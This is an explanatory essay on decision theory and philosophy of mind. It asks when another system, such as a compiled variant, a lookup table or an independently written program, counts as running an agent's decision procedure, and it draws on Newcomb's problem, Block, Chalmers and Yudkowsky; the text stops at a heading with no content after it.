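# Same Behaviour or Same Causal Structure: How an Agent Decides Which Systems Run Its Own Decision Procedure

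## Four programs with one policy, and the question they raise

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and aims. In most decisions, the agent can treat itself as a single system in one place. This is harder when another system reaches the same answer, such as a copy of the agent, a rival who reasons exactly as it does, or a forecaster that runs a model of it. The agent then needs a view about which of these systems run its own decision procedure. That view affects what it expects to follow from a choice, and it may affect which of the systems it takes itself to be. Philosophers and decision theorists have proposed tests based on a system's behaviour, inner workings or history, but these tests sometimes give different results.

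The disagreement appears even in an example small enough to check by hand. An agent faces two boxes. One is clear and holds a visible sum, *a*, which is $1,000, $200,000, $500,000 or $900,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent knows the predictor's accuracy, *p*, which is 0.55, 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99. The four sums and four accuracies make 16 possible inputs, which the four programs below handle.

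- Program A works out two averages. It computes *p* × 1,000,000 for the opaque box alone and *a* + (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 for both boxes, and takes one box if the first figure is larger.
- Program B is a compiled variant of A, which means that a compiler rewrote A automatically to give the same outputs by fewer steps. It checks only whether *p* exceeds (*a* + 1,000,000) / 2,000,000.
- Program C is a lookup table. It stores one output for each of the 16 inputs and computes nothing else.
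- Program D ranks the sum from 1 to 4 and the accuracy from 1 to 4, smallest first, and takes one box if the rank of *p* is at least the rank of *a*.

These are the outputs, with the threshold that B computes for each sum (our arithmetic):

| Sum in the clear box | B's threshold | *p* = 0.55 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.5005 | one box | one box | one box | one box |
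| $200,000 | 0.6 | both | one box | one box | one box |
| $500,000 | 0.75 | both | both | one box | one box |
| $900,000 | 0.95 | both | both | both | one box |

Program A takes one box on ten inputs and both boxes on six. Adding *p* × 1,000,000 to each side of A's inequality and dividing by 2,000,000 gives B's test, so B does the same. C gives the same outputs because its rows are these 16 entries. D matches them because comparing ranks gives the right answer on every input. The lowest threshold lies below 0.55, and each of the others falls between two neighbouring accuracies, so taking one box with the second-smallest sum requires at least the second-lowest accuracy, and so on up.

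The four programs reach their choices in quite different ways. With $200,000 in the clear box and an accuracy of 0.7, A calculates 700,000 and 500,000 and finds that the first is larger. B calculates 0.6 and finds that the accuracy exceeds it. D calculates the ranks 2 and 2. C goes to a row and returns the entry without calculating any intermediate figure.

D's agreement with A is also fragile. If the clear box holds $450,000 and the accuracy stays at 0.7, A compares 700,000 with 750,000 and takes both boxes. D has no rank for $450,000 until somebody supplies one. If it uses the rank of the next lower listed value, the sum and the accuracy both get rank 2 and D takes one box. With $500,000 and an accuracy of 0.8, A takes one box and D takes both. C has no row for either case. B still matches A, at least in exact arithmetic.

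A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs inputs with outputs without specifying a method for computing them. A program is such a method, and many programs can compute the same function. An agent's policy is the complete mapping from its possible inputs to its outputs. Two systems are input-output equivalent over a stated domain if they give the same output for every input in that domain. All four programs are equivalent over the 16 inputs, but only A and B are equivalent over all sums and accuracies.

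A and C differ in their causal topology, the philosopher David Chalmers's term for the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts, whatever the parts are made of. A stores the size of the opaque prize and uses it in both averages, so reducing that stored figure to 400,000 flips four of A's 16 outputs (our arithmetic). No part of C plays such a role, and changing one of its entries changes only one output.

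### Newcomb's problem and the psychological twins

With $1,000 in the clear box and a reliable predictor, the example is Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in an essay of 1969. He came back to it in 1974 and again in 1993, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, recount. The payoffs are these:

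| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Followers of evidential decision theory judge an act by its expected payoff conditional on their having performed it. They ask, in effect, how good the news would be. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the sum. Taking one box has an expected value of *p* × 1,000,000, taking both has 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000, and the first is larger whenever *p* is above 0.5005. This is program A's calculation for the top row of the table, so program A is evidential decision theory reduced to a line of arithmetic. At an accuracy of 0.99 the two values are $990,000 and $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, print $999,000 for the first in one passage, evidently a slip, since they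 reach $990,000 from the same numbers a little later.)

Followers of causal decision theory judge an act only by what it would cause. The predictor has already finished, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. Let *q* be the agent's probability, before it chooses, that the million is there. Taking only the opaque box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*, so the agent doesn't need to work out *q*. Decision theorists say that taking both dominates. A program that follows this principle would take both boxes on all 16 inputs.

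Dominance arguments are unreliable when the act influences the state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who concludes that he should not study because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is that studying raises the chance of passing. A causal decision theorist can reject the student's argument and still accept the dominance argument for taking two boxes, because the choice of boxes does not influence the forecast.

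The dispute between causal and evidential decision theory has lasted because each side can point to a case where the other does badly. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers end up richer, and the usual causal reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality. The case against evidential decision theory is the smoking lesion. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99 times in 100, gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard formulation, an evidential agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though refraining does nothing to prevent the cancer.

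Writers disagree about how accurate the predictor has to be. Nozick thought the puzzle needed near-certainty, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal doubts that people would all do this, and the evidential theory can favour taking one box even below 0.6. In the example, A takes one box at 0.55 when the clear box holds only $1,000.

The same conflict arises between two people in the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The evidential agent cooperates, because her cooperating is strong evidence that her twin does too. The causal agent defects, because she cannot influence her twin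 and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast.

The philosopher David Lewis (1979) connected the two cases by arguing that Newcomb's problem needs only some process that could serve to predict the choice. His best example was simulation, which means putting a replica of the person in a replica of her predicament and seeing what it chooses. A twin is a replica of this sort. In the standard story, the twins also reason in the same way from the same considerations, a detail that the payoffs leave out. Programs A and D do not, even though they make the same choices on all 16 inputs.

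### What A has to decide about the other three

Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running a program. If that program were an exact copy of A, nobody would deny that it runs A's decision procedure. Suppose instead that the program is B, C or D.

The set-up needs two changes. First, a program that always matches A would make a perfect predictor, so if *p* is to be 0.9 or 0.55, the errors must enter after the program has run. For example, Neal mentions a careless assistant who fills the boxes. Second, A must not learn the program's answer before choosing. Neal discusses a story in which a predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. If she knows how philosophy students choose, she can deduce that the opaque box is empty, and she no longer has an evidential reason to leave the $1,000 behind. The same problem would arise if A read its own row of C. So A knows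 what kind of program the predictor uses and that it agrees with A on the 16 inputs, but has not looked up the program's answer.

Whether A should expect to gain or lose by taking one box depends entirely on whether it counts the program in the predictor as running its own procedure. If it does, it imagines that program's output changing along with its own. With $200,000 in the clear box and an accuracy of 0.9, one box is then worth $900,000 and both are worth $300,000, so A gains $600,000 by taking one. If A instead regards the program as a separate thing that has already produced its output, taking one box costs A the $200,000 in the clear box (our arithmetic).

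Of the three theories, only functional decision theory needs an answer to this question. Its followers ask what would happen if their decision function gave a different output, so they have to say which other systems compute that function. They also want to treat a predictor differently from a lesion, so they cannot rely on correlation. An evidential agent asks only whether the outputs are correlated, and on these inputs the outputs of B, C and D are all correlated with A's. It would treat a lesion that tracked A's choices the same way. A causal agent cannot affect any of them and takes both boxes.

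A second matter is which of these programs A could turn out to be. Neal raises it for human participants. He assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which anything that works as a mind does is a mind, so a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person's thoughts is also conscious. Someone deciding whether to take one box or both then cannot tell whether she is the person in the room or the simulation in the predictor. If she is the simulation, her choice determines what goes into the opaque box. Neal concludes that even a causal decision theorist may have good reason to take one box if the simulation cares what happens to the real person. Taking one box would gain the real person a million if the chooser is the simulation, and lose her a thousand if the chooser is the real person. A reader who thinks that such a simulation would have no experience can reject the conclusion, because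 a person who knows that she is conscious then knows that she is not the simulation.

Neal sets aside participants that are computer programs, saying it is not clear that the right choice is the same for them. His argument still suggests that A's two problems can have different answers, because the argument depends on a simulation of the participant's thoughts, and 16 stored entries contain no thoughts. A might reasonably treat C's output as varying with its own when working out the consequences of a choice, yet be certain that it is not C. A might even rule out being B if it can observe its own intermediate results, because an agent that has just calculated the figures 700,000 and 500,000 has done something that B never does.

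### Function, structure and origin

The proposed answers reduce to three criteria. Under the function criterion, a system runs the agent's decision procedure if it gives the same output as the agent for every input. The structure criterion also requires the system to share the agent's relevant causal topology. Under the origin criterion, a system counts if its outputs match the agent's because they derive from the agent's computation, rather than by coincidence.

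Applying the origin criterion requires a history for each program. In this example, a compiler produced B from A, a programmer filled in C by running A 16 times and copying down the results, and another programmer, who had never seen A, wrote D. The verdicts are as follows.

| | Function criterion | Structure criterion | Origin criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program B | counts, on every input | depends which parts are relevant | counts |
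| Program C | counts, on the 16 inputs | does not count | counts |
| Program D | counts, on the 16 inputs only | does not count | does not count |

A familiar intuition supports the function criterion. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which may differ in design and still give equivalent answers. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe multiple implementations of the same mathematical function, whose results agree for logical and not causal reasons. Neither description quite settles whether C meets the criterion, since one can ask whether a table implements a function or only stores some of its values. An agent that uses this criterion must also choose a domain. D passes on 16 inputs and can fail on the seventeenth, so the agent needs a reason for stopping at 16.

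The origin criterion is naturally compared to being told an answer. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, allows that two decision processes can involve the same calculation because one person solved an equation and told the other the result, which is roughly how C relates to A. A commenter on the post *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* describes a similar test, which looks for correlations that would survive a change in the agent's source code. If A had been a different program, the programmer who ran it would have filled C with different entries, but D would have stayed the same.

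Excluding D has a drawback, though, because its match with A is less of a coincidence than it looks. Sixteen inputs with two possible outputs allow 65,536 policies, but only 70 of them respect the obvious constraints that a more accurate predictor never counts against taking one box and a larger sum in the clear box never counts in favour of it (our arithmetic). A sensible designer could arrive at A's policy without knowing about A. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine something like this on a larger scale, with humans and aliens who discover arithmetic independently and build calculators on different sides of the universe. The two calculators agree for a good reason, although neither derives from the other. An agent that insists on derivation has to treat the alien calculator like one that matches by coincidence.

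The structure criterion clearly excludes C, which has none of A's working parts, but it is unclear whether it includes B. The compiler merged A's two averages into a single threshold, so no part of B corresponds to the value of taking both boxes. A and B still look alike in a coarse description, since each combines the sum and the accuracy with a stored figure for the prize and then makes one comparison, but they differ almost everywhere in a step-by-step description. Whether B counts depends on what "relevant" covers, and the 16 outputs cannot determine that.

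## How philosophers separated behaviour from causal organisation, 1981 to 1996

The structure criterion excludes program C because of how it works, even though its outputs are right. Philosophers of mind had already argued about whether inner workings can matter in this way. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that they matter to intelligence, against behaviourists, who held that to be intelligent is just to be able to behave in certain ways. On his view, which he called psychologism, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process information differently.

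### Block's conversation machine

Block began by improving his opponents' position, which came from Alan Turing's test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's 200-line program, which imitated a psychiatrist mainly by picking out key words, did well in short conversations. So Block dropped the judge and granted, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a "sensible" reply. In the improved version, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those that nobody ever makes. Block specified a capacity because a paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, still has it.

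He then described a machine that has this capacity. If the test lasts an hour, only finitely many conversations can fit into it, so a very large team of programmers could in principle write down every one in which the machine's side is sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might base them on a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that open with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine keeps only the recordings that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this until the hour is up.

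In a variant, the programmers store a single reply to each possible remark at each point, arranged as a branching tree. This is a lookup table in the same sense as program C, with the conversation so far as the input and the next sentence as the output. (The original version chooses at random, so it has no fixed policy.)

The programmers have prepared Block's machine for every question that could be asked within the hour, so none can expose it. A longer test requires only a longer list of prepared replies. Block thought the method would extend to a robot's whole behaviour, since an intelligent being could have senses that register only finitely many different stimuli in a given time. Yet he wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how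 it is produced.

Block's psychologism excludes at least one kind of processing without requiring any particular kind. He also imagined Martians who behave just as humans do but whose minds work on different principles, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Someone who accepts Block's argument can therefore dismiss C as a reasoner without dismissing D, which compares ranks while A compares averages.

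### Size, length and the designers' intelligence

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block used the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and arbitrarily assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 sentences could then be any of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree branches only on the judge's 50 remarks, but by our calculation it still has 10⁷⁵⁰ complete branches.

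Block replied that the machine needed only to be logically possible. Behaviourists had offered an analysis of what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes an analysis. This seems right, but it doesn't refute a more modest behaviourism that treats behaviour only as evidence. If no such table can exist in our universe, a long and successful conversation is still very good evidence that something other than table lookup produced it.

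Another objection is that the machine can pass only tests up to some fixed length. Block answered that people are limited too, since no human could pass a test lasting 500 years. His critic might say that people stop because they die or get bored, whereas their language mechanisms could go on indefinitely. Block accepted this, because a critic who distinguishes language mechanisms from memory and motivation is already talking about inner processing. He answered Daniel Dennett the same way. Dennett proposed that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, which is a condition on how the replies are produced. Block also found this condition ambiguous. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, humans may fail it, and if it means postponing the explosion long enough, some variant of his machine may pass.

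The objection about designers bears more directly on the three criteria. Block said that all the intelligence the machine displays belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun for that very conversation. A critic could say much the same of any machine that intelligent people build. Block answered that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would exhibit its own intelligence, even though somebody gave it those methods. He contrasted such a machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, and whose good moves are therefore no evidence that he is clever.

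Block's verdict that the machine is unintelligent rests on its structure rather than its history. In a footnote he considered a machine of the same design that came together by cosmic accident. It would have no programmers to echo, but he judged it just as unintelligent because its information processing is just as elementary. He did call intelligent behaviour a "partly etiological" notion, one that depends on what the behaviour comes from, but the original machine's history only explains why it seems clever. He said the machine lacks "richness" of processing, and admitted that he could not say much about what richness is.

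### The argument that everything computes everything

Any appeal to inner processing needs a way of telling which computation a physical system performs, and two philosophers argued that there isn't one. Hilary Putnam argued this in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) explains his argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a machine that alternates between two states. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, so each of the seven minutes can count as a different state. If we label the rock's condition in the odd-numbered minutes "state one" and its condition in the even-numbered minutes "state two", the rock has alternated exactly as the machine does. The same method works for any other machine of this simple kind. John Searle argued in 1990, in less detail, that under a suitable interpretation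 his wall runs the word processor Wordstar. If any mapping from physical to computational states is allowed, almost anything implements almost any computation, and a table and a reasoner can't differ in what they compute inside.

### Chalmers's conditions for running a program

Chalmers replied by restricting the mapping. The basic idea, as Chalmers, in *On Implementing a Computation*, puts it, is that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. He started with finite-state automata. Such an automaton has finitely many internal states and a set of rules of the form

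(*S*, *I*) → (*S*′, *O*),

which means that in state *S*, on receiving input *I*, it moves to state *S*′ and gives output *O*. A physical system implements the automaton if there is a mapping from its states, inputs and outputs to the formal ones under which every rule holds as a causal fact. Whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to *S* and receives an input that maps to *I*, this must reliably cause a state that maps to *S*′ and an output that maps to *O*.

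The rock fails to implement the automaton for two reasons. First, a slightly different environment after 12:01 could have pushed the rock into a different condition, so its transitions were not reliable. Second, the automaton's rules must also hold for states that the system never enters. An automaton usually has many states that a given run does not visit, and Putnam's construction assigns nothing in the rock to them. The construction reproduces only one run of the machine, just as a videotape of someone's life replays the same events whatever happens around it.

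Chalmers then repaired Putnam's argument. If the rock contains a clock (any part that reliably passes through a fixed sequence of states) and a dial (any part that stays wherever it is set), combinations of their states can stand for the states of any automaton that takes no input, and the rock will follow all the automaton's rules. He concluded that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind.

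Adding inputs helps only to a limited degree. If a system keeps a complete record of its inputs, each possible record can stand for the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. The system then satisfies all the automaton's rules as long as it gives the right outputs, at least for automata whose every state can be reached from the start. Chalmers's example is a device that always outputs zero. With an input record and a dial added, it implements an automaton that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way. He recognised that, by the same reasoning, Block's table may implement the automaton of a real conversationalist.

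Chalmers blamed the fact that the states of these automata have no parts. A combinatorial-state automaton replaces the single state with a list of components, [*S*¹, *S*², …, *S*ⁿ]. Each component has its own possible values and its own rule, which determines its next value from the whole list and the input. To implement one of these automata, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and the rules must hold for every combination of values. With 1,000 components of ten values each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations and at least as many conditions to meet. He saw no reason to suppose that a wall meets them.

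### Program A as a structured automaton

Program A is small enough to write out in this form. Its inputs are the visible sum *a* and the accuracy *p*, and its three components are the stored prize *K*, the value *U* of taking one box and the value *V* of taking both.

| Component | Next value |
|---|---|
| *K* | *K* (unchanged) |
| *U* | *p* × *K* |
| *V* | *a* + (1 − *p*) × *K* |
| Output | one box if the current *U* exceeds the current *V*, otherwise both |

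The choice appears one step after the input. If *K* can be either 1,000,000 or 400,000, then *U* has 8 possible values and *V* has 32. That makes 2 × 8 × 32 = 512 states and, with 16 inputs, 512 × 16 = 8,192 rules (our arithmetic). While the prize stays at 1,000,000, the inputs produce only 16 of those states.

A and C differ in the other states. For instance, *U* is 700,000 whenever the accuracy is 0.7, and *V* is 950,000 when the sum is $500,000 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the two values never occur together. A rule still covers this combination, and its output is both boxes. A running copy of A satisfies this rule, because it would take both boxes if a fault changed the stored *V* to 950,000 just before the comparison.

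The most generous version of C has 16 stored entries and a register that holds the number of the selected row. The whole register cannot stand for both *U* and *V*, because each needs its own region. If the register is split into two halves, one recording the sum and the other the accuracy, the half with the sum cannot stand for *V*. With $200,000 in the clear box, that half is in the same state whether the accuracy is 0.55 or 0.7, but *V* is 650,000 in the first case and 500,000 in the second. Adding a second copy of the row number does not help either. The table reads only one copy, so C's answer does not depend on the other, while A's answer depends on both *U* and *V*. Chalmers considers a similar manoeuvre, in which every component keeps its own record of the inputs, and it also fails when one recombines the components.

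A device that stores answers can still implement the automaton, so storing answers is not what disqualifies C. Such a device could look up *U* in a table of 8 entries, *V* in a table of 32 and the result of the comparison in a table of 256 (our arithmetic). The definition requires only that the parts affect one another in the right pattern, regardless of how each part does its job.

Program B does not implement this automaton either, because it has no part that could stand for *V*. But A also implements simpler automata. If we remove *U* and *V* and count the whole calculation as a single step, *K* is the only component left, and B implements the resulting automaton. C does too, because its whole block of entries can stand for *K*, with the original entries representing 1,000,000 and the same entries with four of them flipped representing 400,000. Removing *K* as well leaves an automaton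 with one state and 16 rules, which is A's policy, and all four programs implement it. The function criterion is therefore the structure criterion applied to the coarsest possible description of A.

Chalmers accepts that a system implements many computations at once, and that no mapping identifies one of them as "the" computation it performs. On his account, whether C implements a given automaton is an objective matter, but his definition does not determine which automaton is A's decision procedure. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, raises the related objection that these automata can do any computation in a single step, so they do not represent algorithms clearly. Later work on causal abstraction, which studies when a coarse causal description is faithful to a finer one, addresses part of this problem.

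The definition also has a flaw that Chalmers himself found. If every component recorded the entire previous state of every other component, the system would trivially satisfy the definition for any computation. A system with three components would triple in size at each step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. No physically realistic system is like this, but Chalmers still thought that such systems should not count. He suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, without working out the details. The definition is not yet a correct analysis by the standard that Block applied to behaviourism, under which a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute an analysis. It also appears too strict, because a computer with virtual memory may keep a single component in different places at different times.

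### What the same causal topology preserves

Chalmers (2012) used these automata to make causal topology precise in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993. A system's causal topology is the pattern of interaction among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the causal links work. The topology stays the same if one stretches or moves the system, swaps a neuron for a chip that responds in the same way, or replaces a mechanical link with an electrical one. A combinatorial-state automaton specifies exactly this pattern by listing the parts, the states each can take and the way they interact. A system has a topology at several levels of detail. For a mind, Chalmers says, the relevant level must be fine enough to determine what causes behaviour, which for the brain is probably the level of neurons or higher.

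He calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the topology. Most properties don't survive. An aeroplane on the ground can keep its causal topology, but it is no longer flying, and a digestive system rebuilt in metal would eventually stop digesting. Chalmers claims that mental properties are different. States such as belief and learning survive because their causal role defines them, apart from whatever they owe to the environment. (A person who knows something no longer knows it if she moves to a place where it is false.)

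Conscious experience needs a separate argument, because it is doubtful that a causal role defines what it is like to see red. Chalmers supposes that two systems, one made of neurons and the other of silicon, share a causal topology but have different experiences. If the neurons are replaced with equivalent chips a few at a time, two systems along the way must differ in less than a tenth of their parts and yet have different experiences. Chalmers then imagines taking one of these two and installing the other's silicon circuit next to the corresponding neurons, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch might change a red experience to a blue one, but everything the system does and is disposed to do would stay the same, so it could not notice the change, however often the switch flipped. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that experience depends only on topology. The argument persuades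 only someone who already thinks that a change in experience must be able to make some causal difference.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, had already denied that running the right program is enough for a mind. In his Chinese room, a person follows a program by hand and produces the right Chinese answers without understanding any Chinese. Chalmers replies that the person only keeps the process going, and that if the slips of paper interact as a Chinese speaker's neurons do, the whole system has the same topology and understands. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, holds that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it, much as a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. Chalmers answers that a hurricane requires wind and air, whereas a mind requires only the right organisation. Since the two disagree about whether organisation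 is enough for a mind, the hurricane comparison alone does not settle the question.

Block would also have disagreed with part of this. He thought a robot that worked out a person's replies from a description of her psychology might have no thoughts of its own. His reason, given in another footnote, was that the causal relations among the robot's states may not mirror those among ours. That is close to Chalmers's test, so the two seem to differ mainly over which simulations pass it.

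Chalmers argues that the same topology is sufficient for the same mental life, but not that it is necessary. Block's Martians are a good reason to doubt that it is necessary, at least for intelligence. The structure criterion treats shared topology as necessary for a different purpose, which is identifying the systems that run an agent's decision procedure. Suppose a predictor forecasts Aunt Bertha's choice of boxes by consulting the programmers' tree, and the programmers worked out her replies from an accurate theory of her psychology. Bertha may agree with Block that nothing in the tree thinks, but she still has to decide whether to treat the stored reply as fixed or as varying with her choice. Block could ignore the tree's history because a tree produced by accident is just as mindless as one compiled carefully. Bertha has less reason to ignore it, since the programmers would have stored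 a different reply if her psychology had been different. Yudkowsky later built an argument on where such lookup tables come from.

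## Where a lookup table comes from, and the first theories of choosing a computation's output

Block could judge his machine without knowing who had filled it in. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that anyone who imagines such a machine should also explain where it came from. His example was a "giant lookup table" (GLUT) that would replace a whole brain with a stored response to every possible course of sensation. GAZP stands for his "generalized anti-zombie principle", where a zombie is something that behaves just like a person but is not conscious. Yudkowsky didn't state the principle formally, but he concluded that someone who traces talk about consciousness back to its causes will generally find a conscious being among them.

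### Where the improbability comes from

Yudkowsky modelled his argument on a game that the physicist Richard Feynman played with his father, in which they traced the energy of a wind-up toy back to the sun. Yudkowsky traced improbability instead. His argument has four steps:

1. Of all the tables of the right size, only a minute fraction would talk like a person.
2. A process that takes no account of how people talk would almost certainly produce some other table.
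3. Anyone who supposes that such a table exists should therefore suppose that something singled it out.
4. Whatever singled it out had information about how conscious people talk, and that information came, directly or indirectly, from a conscious person.

He applied this to several ways of making the table. If somebody computed the entries from a specification of a human brain, the table relays a person's speech as a mobile phone does. If somebody generated every possible table and picked one whose outputs read like a person's speech, the source is whoever did the picking, and the table relays that source's speech with one extra step. Yudkowsky replied to the case of a lucky random draw that a philosopher who stipulates it has selected the table himself by specifying the story, and the philosopher is conscious. He added, only as his opinion, that a table actually produced by luck would not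 be conscious.

A commenter objected that a copied table and a lucky one could be physically identical, so it would be odd if only one of them were conscious. Yudkowsky's remarks don't commit him to that, because he compares the copied table to a phone, which isn't conscious even when the person speaking through it is. On this reading, the tables differ only in whether their answers come from a speaker, so the argument supports a conclusion about the table's source and leaves open whether a table could itself be conscious.

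One of the more damaging objections came from a commenter who pointed out that life began with a lucky accident and that natural selection, which has no mind, accounts for the rest of the improbability. Step 4 is therefore too strong, because a selection process can produce a match without using the thing it matches. Suppose somebody fills many 16-row tables at random, tests each one in the box game against predictors of the stated accuracies, and keeps whichever table wins most. Given enough rounds, she will end up with program C's entries, even though nobody has ever run program A.

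Another difficulty is that coin tosses are equally unlikely to produce any particular table, including one that outputs gibberish. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] GAZP vs. GLUT*, a thread that reopened the discussion in 2012, proposed tracing complexity instead of improbability, where an object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The shortest program for a table that talks like a person is probably similar to a conscious human, so someone who expects the world to follow short programs should infer a human nearby. This repairs the first step, but it identifies the simplest possible source, which need not be the actual one. A program shorter than A, such as B, could have generated C's entries.

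The argument is also much weaker for small tables. There are 65,536 ways to fill in C's 16 rows, so agreement with A favours copying over coin-tossing by 65,536 to 1. But if a sensible designer is equally likely to choose any of the 70 policies that respect the obvious constraints, agreement favours copying over independent design by only 70 to 1. If A initially thought independent design 1,000 times more likely than copying, it should still think independent design about 14 times more likely (our arithmetic).

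### The origin criterion in full

Yudkowsky was writing about consciousness and did not offer a rule for decisions. Adapted to decisions, his reasoning gives the origin criterion. Over a stated domain of inputs, a system runs an agent's decision procedure if it meets three conditions:

- It gives the agent's output on every input in the domain.
- The process that fixed its outputs ran or read the agent's program, or used results that somebody obtained by doing so.
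- If the agent's program had given a different output on one of those inputs, that process would have given the system the different output too.

The derivation must lead back to the agent's program, not to the run in which the agent is now choosing. A predictor finishes its work before that run begins, so nothing in the predictor could derive from the run. Two copies made from one program therefore also satisfy the criterion with respect to each other.

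The third condition settles some awkward cases. Suppose the programmer already owned a table, ran A 16 times to test it, and found that it matched. The table counts if she would have thrown it away and looked for another after a mismatch, but not if she would have used it regardless, even though she ran A and the entries agree. What she would have done may be hard to establish, and there may not even be a definite answer.

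A's reason to care about C's history is clearest when A has not read the whole table. Suppose A has checked 15 of the 16 inputs and found that C's outputs match its own. The remaining input has $200,000 in the clear box and an accuracy of 0.7. If a programmer copied C from A, the last entry is certain to match. If coin tosses filled the table, the 15 matches are irrelevant and the chance of a match is one half. The chance is also one half if a designer chose at random from the 70 sensible policies, because either answer in that row would respect the constraints (our arithmetic). When A already knows that all 16 entries agree, as in the original example, this reason disappears. The origin criterion then rests entirely on the idea that A should not treat a match as under its control if C would have stayed the same had A been different.

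### How large a table has to be

Programmers sometimes use lookup tables. Yudkowsky's example, multiplying two numbers from 1 to 100, needs 10,000 entries. A table for conversations of 20 remarks, each of ten words from an 850-word vocabulary, would need about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. In the box example, four bits identify the input, so C has 2⁴ = 16 rows. Each extra bit doubles the number of rows. An input of 300 bits, about 37 characters of ordinary text, requires 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ (our arithmetic). An agent with inputs of that size can be confident that no predictor contains a complete table of its policy.

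*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns this into a test for a closed box whose program length is known. A program that calculates a function has the same length however many inputs one tries, whereas a table must grow with the number of inputs it answers. The post defines a lookup table as a program that stores a representation of every input and output and searches through them. Compression can shorten the entries, but only up to a point. Let *N* be the total number of entries, counting inputs and outputs together, and let *nᵢ* be the number of times the *i*-th distinct entry occurs. If each entry needs a codeword that a search can tell apart from the others, the best code gives that entry log₂(*N*/*nᵢ*) bits, so the smallest table has a length of

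*L* = Σ *nᵢ* log₂(*N*/*nᵢ*).

When all the entries are different, this comes to *N* log₂ *N*. If a box answers correctly on so many inputs that *L* exceeds the length of its program, the program cannot be a table.

The test doesn't work against C. C's 16 inputs each occur once, "one box" occurs ten times and "both" six times, which gives *L* ≈ 111 bits. A's inequality alone, typed as `p*1000000>a+(1-p)*1000000`, takes 25 characters, or 200 bits at eight bits each. If the table's rows are looked up by position, the inputs don't need to be stored, so C could shrink to 16 bits (our arithmetic). The post acknowledges that a table may be the shorter program when there are few inputs.

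Passing the test shows only that the program is not a pure table. It may still calculate a different function that agrees with the expected one on the inputs tried, as D does. It may also combine calculation with a table, like a program described in the comments that divides a number by 10 and looks up the square of the remainder in a short table. The post's author counted this as calculating the function because the program has a fixed length and is right on every input. A commenter suggested that the number of distinct outputs gives a safer lower limit on the size of any table inside a program. That limit is very low for A, which has only two outputs.

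A predictor can also avoid the size problem by keeping a cache of results from past runs. If it has run A on a million different 300-bit inputs, the cache needs a million rows instead of 10⁹⁰. When one of those inputs comes up again, the predictor can look up the answer without rerunning A. The cache meets the origin criterion on the inputs it holds and has no answer for the rest. An agent could easily meet a predictor that has stored the one answer the predictor needs, even though complete tables may be physically impossible.

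### Timeless decision theory

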